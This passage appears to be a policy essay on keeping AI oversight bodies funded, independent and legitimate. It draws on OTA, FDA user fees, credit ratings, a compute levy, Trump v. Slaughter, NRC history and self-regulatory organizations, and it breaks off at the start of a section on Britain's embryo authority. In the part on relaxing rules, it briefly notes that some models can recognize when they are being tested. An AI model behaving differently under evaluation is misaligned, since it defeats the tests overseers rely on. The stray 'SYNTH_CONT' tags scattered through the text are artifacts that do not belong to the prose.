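Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that technical capacity written into statute is more likely to survive a change of administration, and the evidence on agency lifetimes supports this. But an agency also needs appropriations. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its staff when Congress stopped funding it, although the law that created it is still in force.

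Members of Congress have tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment for 25 years. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, introduced a bill in 2001 and another in 2003 that attracted 65 cosponsors. In 2016 the House rejected an amendment providing $2.5 million by 223 votes to 179. It approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Support then shrank. Duffany counts 51 cosponsors for a bill to modernize the office in 2019, 31 for the next version and 11 for the one after that. Public concern about AI has not produced much demand for the office. In May 2025 only 34 House members, all Democrats, signed a request for $6 million. A Pew poll that September found that 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high or very high.

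The latest bill, introduced in October 2026, has a Republican cosponsor, Jay Obernolte. It tries to fix the old office's slowness by requiring answers to questions within two weeks, but it specifies no funding. Will (2026) notes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that Congress had only about two months left to pass it.

Opponents of a revival point to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has taken over some of the work. The GAO published only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to early 2020, but it created a dedicated team in 2019 and published close to 40 between then and September 2025. That team is also vulnerable to budget cuts. A 2025 House bill would have cut the GAO's budget by about half, and the agency's head warned that it would have to reduce its scientific work. A large agency has more power to defend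 a small unit than the unit would have alone, but it may also cut that unit first.

An AI oversight body should therefore be useful to many legislators before it needs their votes. It could give any member a short factual answer within days and reserve long studies for questions that need them. It should answer members of the minority party as promptly as committee chairs, since the minority may later control its budget.

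### Where the money can come from

A yearly appropriation keeps an oversight body answerable to elected politicians, but a single bad budget year can leave it short of money. A multi-year fund, approved in one vote to cover perhaps five years, can keep the body running through a temporary loss of interest. It also makes hiring easier, because candidates can see that their salaries will last. But a fixed sum may be too small after a jump in AI ability, and a later legislature can take back what remains.

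An oversight body can avoid the annual vote on its budget by charging the industry. A company pays a user fee for being overseen, such as a charge for each model it submits. A levy is a compulsory charge on everyone who does a certain activity, such as buying computing power, whether or not they need the body's services.

Politicians can still cut funding that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator of lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve without one. In 2025 Congress lowered the cap on that money from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent. But the cut required an act of Congress, whereas a yearly appropriation runs out if Congress does nothing.

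### What drug fees bought

The FDA has the longest useful record of user fees among safety regulators. By the late 1980s companies often waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug, and patients with AIDS were demanding faster access. Congress introduced the fees in 1992 and has renewed them every five years since. By the early 2020s, fees from all the industries it regulates supplied nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

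The user fees paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, as GAO reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002).

The effect on safety is less clear. GAO found that 5.3 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years after the law later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.1 percent in the eight years before. Those percentages are based on a small number of drugs, and in a 2005 study Ernst Berndt and colleagues found no significant difference. Some of the same economists, led by Tomas Philipson, later estimated that faster approval had saved at least 140,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000.

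Deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely to need a severe warning later or to leave the market. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their conclusion. If they are right, an AI oversight body could accept industry funding without promising to finish every test by a fixed date.

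The effects of depending on fees show most clearly in the limits on how the FDA could spend them. For the first ten years, it could not use them to monitor drugs already on sale, although patients needed that work as much as companies needed quick decisions. To keep collecting fees, the agency also had to maintain its own spending on reviews, which left less for other work. Before each renewal of the fee program, it negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay. Over time, these arrangements pull the agency's effort toward speed, even if no reviewer favors a company.

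Under a 2017 change, drug companies now pay about four-fifths of their total FDA fees as annual charges and a fifth when they apply for approval, so the FDA's income does not collapse in a year with few applications. A similar split would suit an AI body well, because one that charged only for each new model would run short of money during a plateau, when it should be rebuilding its tests and training staff.

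### When the rated party pays

Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded AI evaluation with credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for these ratings. Then Moody's, and later Standard & Poor's, began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds. These issuers could take their business to whichever agency gave higher ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

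*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, tests whether charging issuers instead of investors leads to higher ratings. For a few years in the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

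The FDA's record is better partly because a drug company cannot go to a rival agency and pays the same fee whether or not its drug is approved. AI evaluation would become more like credit rating if developers could choose among several approved testers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result cannot show how much the payment mattered, but an AI oversight body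 could adopt all of them.

For standards, Nguyen and colleagues would go further. They would keep AI companies from funding the process that defines "safe" and "tested", and direct industry money to shared testing tools instead. This makes sense because a biased standard affects every later test, while outsiders can check a tool by running it.

### A levy that survives a slump

Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer would then provide enough of the money to threaten the body by withholding it, and the levy would also cover foreign models run on American computers. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing power.

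Suppose the levy is 0.05 percent and annual spending on compute is $500 billion. It raises $250 million. If spending then falls by 60 percent to $200 billion, the same levy raises only $100 million, and the body has to dismiss much of its staff. A limit on the percentage alone would not prevent this, because the percentage has not changed. The law would need a floor in dollars, so that

revenue = max($200 million, 0.05% × compute spending)

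To meet the floor in the slump, the rate would have to double to 0.1 percent. Companies would pay a higher rate just when they were short of money, and they would lobby to abolish the floor. The fund that subsidizes American telephone and internet service has had to raise its rate much further, from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025, as the revenue it charges has shrunk.

A reserve would reduce the problem. If the body spent only $200 million in each of two good years, it would save $100 million, enough to cover the gap in the first year of the slump without raising the rate. The legislature would have to promise not to spend the savings on something else, and it could break that promise. The rate should also have a ceiling, and part of the income should stay fixed. Otherwise, a body whose budget grew with every new data center would have a reason not to slow the industry.

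Investor sentiment about AI can turn quickly. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Yet METR's results from the same weeks showed AI time horizons growing faster than before. A government that used share prices to measure AI ability would have cut its testing budget during some of the fastest progress on record.

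A levy on spending would have held up better than one on market value, at least at first, because companies plan data centers years ahead. If investors stayed away, however, spending would eventually fall. The floor would matter most then, because the models already in use would be as capable as before.

### Forecasts that someone scores

Steady money is of limited use if the body's judgment swings with the news. One remedy is for staff to publish forecasts as probabilities and have an outsider score them later. The usual method is the Brier score, the average of

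(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast whether each of ten dangerous abilities will appear within a year.

| Forecaster | Chance given to each ability | Score if 3 appear | Score if 7 appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 80% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Moderate | 30% | 0.21 | 0.37 |
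| Skeptic | 5% | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The moderate does best in the slower year and the enthusiast in the faster one. A body that promotes its best forecaster after one year might be rewarding the person whose temperament suited that year. The body needs scores from several years, including at least one in which progress changed speed.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting other subjects, were among the least accurate. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still guessed too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted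 that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

An official who had dismissed every bold prediction as marketing would therefore have been badly unprepared. Company leaders have an interest in exaggerating, but their forecasts were no worse than those of disinterested people. Still, Todd's exercise covers only 18 months of rapid growth, and the same optimism would have scored badly during a plateau. An oversight body should score company forecasts alongside its own and weight each source by its record.

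Even good forecasts will often be wrong, so the body also needs a plan for each trajectory before it knows which one it is on. With $200 million a year, it might commit $140 million to work that every trajectory requires, such as inspections, standard tests and secure computers. It could allocate another $40 million each year based on its measurements and keep $20 million for a sudden jump. During steady growth, the $40 million would mostly pay for harder tests. During a plateau, that money could go to training and to studying how people misuse existing models.

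Tying priorities to measurements makes them harder to change arbitrarily. The body might increase spending on a danger when two independent tests show a rise in the relevant AI ability, and require written reasons for any other large shift. After the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, for example, it could use the reserve to hire cryptographers without stopping its tests of whether AI systems can help people make biological weapons. Each serious danger would keep a minimum budget even in quiet years. Some money should also go to open-ended exploration, to look for abilities that nobody has thought to measure.

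### Relaxing rules when harms fail to appear

Steady judgment includes admitting when a fear was exaggerated. American biologists did this with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, partly because bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and cause cancer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

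The first rules, in 1976, banned some experiments and required others to use secure laboratories and weakened bacteria. NIH also paid for direct tests of the danger. Researchers in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval in advance.

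The committee turned to reviewing proposals for gene therapy, which alters patients' cells. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then discovered that researchers using the same kind of virus as that trial to deliver genes had promptly told it about only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The earlier calm was partly due to missing reports, so NIH tightened its reporting rules. As the field matured and the FDA took on most of the oversight, reviews of individual proposals became less useful. NIH ended them in 2019 and gave the committee a new name and a broader role advising on emerging technologies.

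Some of this gradual learning is possible with AI. A body can start with strict rules, test the feared harm directly and relax the rules that turn out to be unnecessary. Like NIH, it can pay for the experiments instead of waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. Developers already use isolated computers much as the biologists used secure laboratories.

However, the bacteria of 1980 were essentially the same as those of 1976, so each safe experiment made the next one less worrying. A new frontier model may have abilities that earlier models lacked, so years without harm from those models are much weaker evidence that the new one is safe. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, which bacteria could not do. And NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants that laboratories depended on, while AI developers mostly use private money.

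An oversight body could relax duties for particular models instead of for AI as a whole. If many people had used a model for two years without serious incidents, and the reporting rules were working, that model could move to lighter supervision. Each substantially more capable model would still start under the full rules. Permission to publish a model's weights should require stronger evidence, because the body could not reverse the release if the evidence proved wrong.

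## Independence from politicians and from industry

Politicians and developers will both try to influence decisions about when a model qualifies for lighter supervision. A minister may want to spare a company that supports the government or punish one that has criticized it. A developer can offer jobs to officials or threaten to build its data centers abroad. An independent body can base its decisions on the evidence even when the government or the industry would prefer a different outcome.

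Independence also weakens democratic control. Voters cannot remove an independent official who makes a bad decision, as they can a president, and many will not know that the official exists. This matters less for questions of fact, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, because an election should not change the answer. But how much delay the public should accept to reduce that danger is partly a question of values, on which testers have no special authority. The case for independence is therefore strongest for testing models and publishing the results, and weaker for deciding how much risk a country should accept.

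American law long relied on for-cause removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Congress usually combined it with a commission of several members, long fixed terms, and a limit on how many members could come from one party.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended most of this protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He said they were out of step with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 ruling that had upheld the protection for FTC commissioners.

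Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. Presidents need subordinates to help enforce the laws, and Roberts reasoned that a president who cannot dismiss them cannot answer to voters for what they do. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of departments. In its 1935 ruling, the Court had called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" instead of executive. Roberts replied that the modern commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and that all of this is executive power. A regulator of AI developers would want most of the same powers.

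Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating such commissions for about 140 years, and that the Constitution leaves the choice to them. She accepted that accountability to the president matters but thought expertise and impartiality matter too. She pointed out that reserving seats for both parties achieves little if a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. Roberts answered that independent agencies were never free of politics, because an agency protected from the president tends to depend more on Congress.

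Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effects. Congress may have given the commissions such broad powers because it believed that presidents would not control them. Presidents now do, and a president would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. A president could likewise misuse any AI mandate flexible enough to keep up with the technology, so the legislators who vote for one should imagine it in the hands of a president they distrust.

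On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept at a distance from the president. They also held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. Lower courts still have to decide whether the allegation is true and serious enough to justify dismissal. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. An AI oversight body has no such early predecessor, so it probably could not use the Federal Reserve's exception.

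Roberts did not decide whether a president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise no executive power, and he gave investigating and informing as possible examples of non-executive work. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could therefore probably set up an AI testing office that reports to it, as the Government Accountability Office does, and whose director the president could not dismiss. The office could test models that developers supplied voluntarily and publish the results. It could not fine a company or block a release, and demanding models from unwilling developers might come too close to executive power.

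### What Congress can still do

Congress has other ways to limit a president's control over a regulator. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes several. Congress can require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must take part before a commission acts. It can require more than a simple majority for some decisions. It can also make more posts subject to Senate confirmation, prescribe procedures the agency must follow, or divide an agency's powers among several bodies.

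Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and the law requires four votes for any major decision, so at least one minority member has to agree. If the president dismisses both minority members, the remaining three cannot make a major decision until the Senate confirms somebody new. The rule prevents one party from using the commission against its opponents.

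The same rule does not stop a president who wants the commission to do nothing, because leaving seats empty is enough to halt its work. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of more than 3,000 cases. During a jump in AI ability, even a few weeks without a quorum could be too long.

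An AI law should therefore require extra votes only for decisions that ought to be difficult, such as a long halt or permission to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Senior technical staff could order tests without a vote, but they have less job security than they used to. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule placed tens of thousands more federal posts in a category with weaker protection against dismissal.

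Senate confirmation lets senators reject an unqualified or compromised nominee, but it does not stop the president from later dismissing a good official. Procedural duties last longer because they bind whoever holds the post. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons that a court can examine. Actions under the export control law behind the restrictions of June 2026 are exempt from most of these duties, which is partly why the Commerce Department could act without publishing its findings. An AI law could let officials act first in an emergency but require written findings within a few days and allow the developer to challenge them in court.

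### The nuclear regulators

American nuclear regulation had nearly every traditional protection, and its history shows how much those protections achieved. It began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which a 1954 law told both to encourage private nuclear power and to keep it safe. These jobs conflicted, because an official who found a serious fault in a reactor design was damaging the agency's own project. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973 on the emergency systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its safety criteria.

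In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. A new energy agency took over research and promotion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. The NRC has five commissioners, who serve five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the law lets the president dismiss them only for cause.

The NRC inherited the old agency's regulatory staff, and attitudes changed slowly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC's work. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's lid, leaving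 only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

Supporters of nuclear power have long complained that the NRC is too strict. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the text of President Trump's Executive Order 14300, accuses the agency of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the downsides of that caution, including pollution from other energy sources. According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Regulation explains only part of this decline. Licensing those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years, and building them then took more than eleven, at over twice the expected cost.

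President Trump's order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, to cut staff while strengthening licensing, and to rewrite its regulations with help from the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, his cost-cutting team. Some of this had democratic backing beyond the president, since Congress had already directed the NRC in a 2024 act not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

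Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. Hanson was the first commissioner fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Critics and supporters of nuclear power both objected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025) called the dismissal an attack on the agency's independence. The American Nuclear Society (2025), which wants more reactors, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. Three Mile Island Alert's *Trump’s NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike* noted that the commission needs three members for a quorum and that another seat might soon be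 vacant. A year later, after *Slaughter*, the protection Hanson had relied on looked unlikely to survive a court challenge. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the NRC among the agencies whose protections are now vulnerable.

By September 2026 the overhaul covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They were most concerned about a proposal to replace the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. They also asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. AI oversight bodies should decide what results would lead them to restore a rule before they relax it, because at that point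 nobody has to admit a mistake.

The NRC was also relying less on outside advice. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports a rule that limits the agency's independent safety committee mainly to new designs and significant safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the change. Another rule lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still identify differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in 2026, defended the agency's autonomy with the phrase used as the headline of Acharya's *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (2026). He also argued that soaring demand for power requires faster licensing.

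It is too early to tell whether any of this has made reactors less safe. Serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little.

The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission, which separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, is still worth copying. CAISI, the American AI testing center, has a milder version of the commission's conflict because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. But the split did not keep the White House from influencing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) through deadlines, staff cuts and a dismissal. A young AI body would also be more fragile than the NRC. A hostile administration could empty a small testing center in months, but it would need years to dismantle the NRC, which has half a century of written rules and inspectors stationed at every operating plant.

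### A private regulator with a public supervisor

If the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator, one response is to put much of the work outside the government. Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI in April 2026. In June Google published a version called FARO, and in July Demis Hassabis called for a similar body and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an SRO that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it.

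Thomas's version is the most detailed. Every frontier developer would have to follow the organization's rules. American developers would elect some of its board members, but foreign developers would have no vote. Companies that offer open-weight models would answer directly to the government supervisor, a larger CAISI separated from NIST but still in the Commerce Department.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

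The supervisor would approve every rule. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the organization's response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the organization working, because its easiest course would otherwise be to write the minimum the law requires and stop. To prevent the supervisor from taking over, the law would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons, and allow appeals to a court.

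The organization's auditors would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Most disputes would end in an agreed correction. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The organization would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and orders to suspend a model.

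Thomas argues that independence would now come from the private board, because the president could not dismiss its members. That protection is only partial, because the president could dismiss the supervisor, and the supervisor approves the board's rules and budget. An administration that opposed AI regulation could leave the board in place and reject everything it proposed. The board's staff could usefully keep testing models and publishing results until the existing budget ran out, but they would have no new rules to enforce.

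Courts might also decide that Thomas's board is not really private. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to oversee auditors. The SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB as part of the government and struck down its members' strong protection against dismissal. In 2021, under a new administration, the SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chairman. Thomas's board would choose its own later members, which makes it more like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. But Congress, or a committee that includes political representatives, would have to choose the first independent governors, and a challenger would use that to argue that they are government officials.

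Making the organization more private would strengthen objections under the private nondelegation doctrine, the reason the government has to approve an SRO's rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the doctrine has already affected FINRA. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case, because expulsion would effectively put the firm out of business. An order that kept an AI model off the market could do similar damage, so courts would probably require similar review, which would slow the organization down.

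Supervision of the securities industry has also grown over time. In the 1930s SEC chairman William O. Douglas compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door, hoping never to use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the industry's rules and penalties. The Cato Institute expects an AI version to follow the same path, and to do so sooner if it held more powers.

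Industry might gain control first. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually develop conflicts of interest. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so industry would have a 12 to 10 majority if two public governors regularly sided with it. A margin of two or three on an AI board would be about as thin. Under Thomas's appointment rule, the industry governors could also reject any independent candidate they considered too strict.

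Thomas replies that developers want their rivals inspected, and that each rule burdens some firms more than others, so some member will always favor enforcing it. This is plausible for a rule that only one company finds hard to meet, but much less so for a rule that would slow every developer down, such as a long delay before they use new models internally. A larger independent majority would help. On a board with nine independent governors and four from industry, three of the independent governors would have to change sides before the industry could win a vote. The independent governors should also choose their own successors, after hearing the industry's objections.

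The Cato Institute would replace the single organization with several smaller ones. A private body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for testing. Private experts would test and audit, while a government agency would either impose fines and suspensions itself or review them before they took effect. This would avoid many of the legal problems, and the supervisors would already know their subjects. But every supervising agency would answer to the same president, and a danger that fell between two subjects might go unsupervised. Developers could also try to steer a model toward the most lenient body.

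### Spreading authority

Another approach is to ensure that no single office can stop oversight, whoever controls that office. Asterisk borrows the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working, though less well, after a part fails, as when an aircraft can still land after losing an engine. In AI policy, this would mean giving Congress, the states, the courts and employees their own ways to discover a danger and act on it.

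The benefit depends on whether each office can act alone or needs the others to agree. If *n* offices each have a chance *p* of being hostile or passive, and they fail independently, then

P(all fail) = *p*^*n* and P(all act) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of four offices has a *p* = 30 percent chance of failing to act, all four fail less than 1 percent of the time, so a danger that any one of them can investigate will rarely be ignored. But if all four must agree, the chance that they all act is only 24 percent. Real offices do not fail independently, because one party may control several of them and the same companies lobby them all, so the benefit of having four is smaller than these figures suggest. Letting each office act alone also makes mistakes more likely. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly ordering a halt, the chance that at least one does so is about 19 percent. Each office should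 therefore be able to investigate and publish alone, but a long halt should require a court's agreement.

This approach includes a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a serious danger to the public, even if their employer has broken no law. An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go directly to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Asterisk acknowledges that a hostile department could rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, but it would at least have to state its position publicly. Six months is a long time in AI, though, and the case would be about the employee's job rather than the model.

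Asterisk would also give state attorneys general, who enforce state law, access to a federally funded network of technical experts. States such as California and New York have laws for frontier developers but few people who can judge a developer's tests. Asterisk suggests basing the network at the FTC, which already works with the states. After *Slaughter*, the FTC looks like a weak choice, because a president could dismiss commissioners who helped a state sue a favored company. An office run jointly by several states would be safer but would have less money. Congress could still undermine that office by overriding the state laws it would help enforce.

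Written rules cannot replace these separate offices. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) formally models governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. In the model, clear standards and good records make open violations easier to catch, but they also show a later government exactly what will pass review, so it can pursue improper aims while its paperwork looks correct. The model is about AI inside the civil service, but a detailed safety checklist could have the same weakness. Officials who wanted to help a particular developer could learn which tests and wording would satisfy a court. They would find it harder to satisfy an outside team that can choose its own tests.

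The main drawback of spreading authority is slower action, as Asterisk concedes. Even a government with good intentions would face several investigations, conflicting requests and lawsuits. This may be tolerable during steady growth, when the offices have time to compare their findings. During a sudden jump, one office must be able to impose a short delay immediately and have the others review its decision afterwards. Developers would also face repeated demands for the same information. A common reporting form and a rule that lets offices share test results securely would remove much of this repetition without giving any office control over the others.

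### Britain and the European Union

Britain could make an AI regulator independent more easily than the United States could, but it has not done so. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to security and crime. They did not need a new law to do this. Being inside a government department gives the institute influence and access to intelligence agencies, but it would make an unwelcome finding easier to suppress.

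Many British regulators are arm's-length bodies, which ministers fund or appoint but do not run from day to day. Examples include Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Under government guidance, a body may qualify for this status if its work is technical, needs political impartiality, or involves establishing facts independently of ministers. Testing AI models arguably meets all three conditions.

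The British Parliament can give the head of an AI regulator strong protection against dismissal, but the next Parliament can take it away, and no court would stop either. Ministers can also apply pressure without legislation. In January 2025 the government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out the chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority. His interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business. The authority's legal powers did not change, but its staff almost certainly understood what the government wanted. A British AI regulator would be better protected if a parliamentary committee had to approve both the appointment and any early dismissal of its head.

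The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which protects it well from pressure by any one national government. Commissioners must not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. But nothing protects the Office from the Commission's other aims. The Office enforces the AI Act and also runs programs to develop and promote European AI. The United States separated those two roles for nuclear power in 1974.

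The Commission also negotiates trade agreements, and the United States has repeatedly objected to European rules for its technology companies. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly postponed a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns. It imposed the fine, of almost €3 billion, a few days later. The AI Office could face the same pressure if it wanted to restrict an American model during a trade dispute, and a delay of a few days might matter more in that case.

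The AI Act provides a partial check by setting up a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a model they suspect is dangerous. The Office does not have to act on an alert, but a written warning would make inaction harder to defend later, especially if the panel could publish it. Moving enforcement to a separate agency would go further, but EU case law since 1958 limits how much discretion the institutions can delegate to such an agency. It would probably have more freedom to test models and advise on them than to decide which ones to restrict.

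## Earning and keeping public legitimacy

Independence protects an oversight body from pressure, but people also need a reason to accept its decisions. A body has legitimacy when the people it affects, including those it rules against, believe it has the right to decide. If it lacks legitimacy, a developer ordered to hold back a model will look for a politician to cancel the order, and few voters will object if one does.

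### Three sources of legitimacy

People may accept an oversight body's decision because the body had lawful authority to make it and followed a fair procedure. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Belief that the authorities were legitimate predicted obedience to the law better than fear of punishment did, and that belief depended heavily on fair treatment. Officials caught by surprise may resort to using a law for something its drafters never imagined, as happened with the export controls of June 2026. Even people who agree with the result may then doubt that it was lawful.

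Good results also earn acceptance, as the FDA found after it kept thalidomide off the American market. But the public does not judge all results equally. Javorsky notes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that drug regulators have little incentive to take risks, because a bad approval brings political trouble. An AI oversight body could lose its reputation if a model passed every test and then caused a disaster, or if progress stalled after the body had warned of dangers and delayed several products.

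The third source of legitimacy is giving the people affected a say, and an unexpected development can change who those people are. A body might consult security experts about hacking and then find that the next models threaten truck drivers' jobs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. One body cannot regulate all of these, but it can measure some of them and tell people which agency handles the rest.

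A new oversight body has no results to point to, so at first it has to earn legitimacy through procedure and participation. Britain's regulator of embryo research is a good example.

### The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

In 1978 doctors in England delivered Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF). IVF often leaves spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. Opponents saw this as experimenting on human beings. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules.

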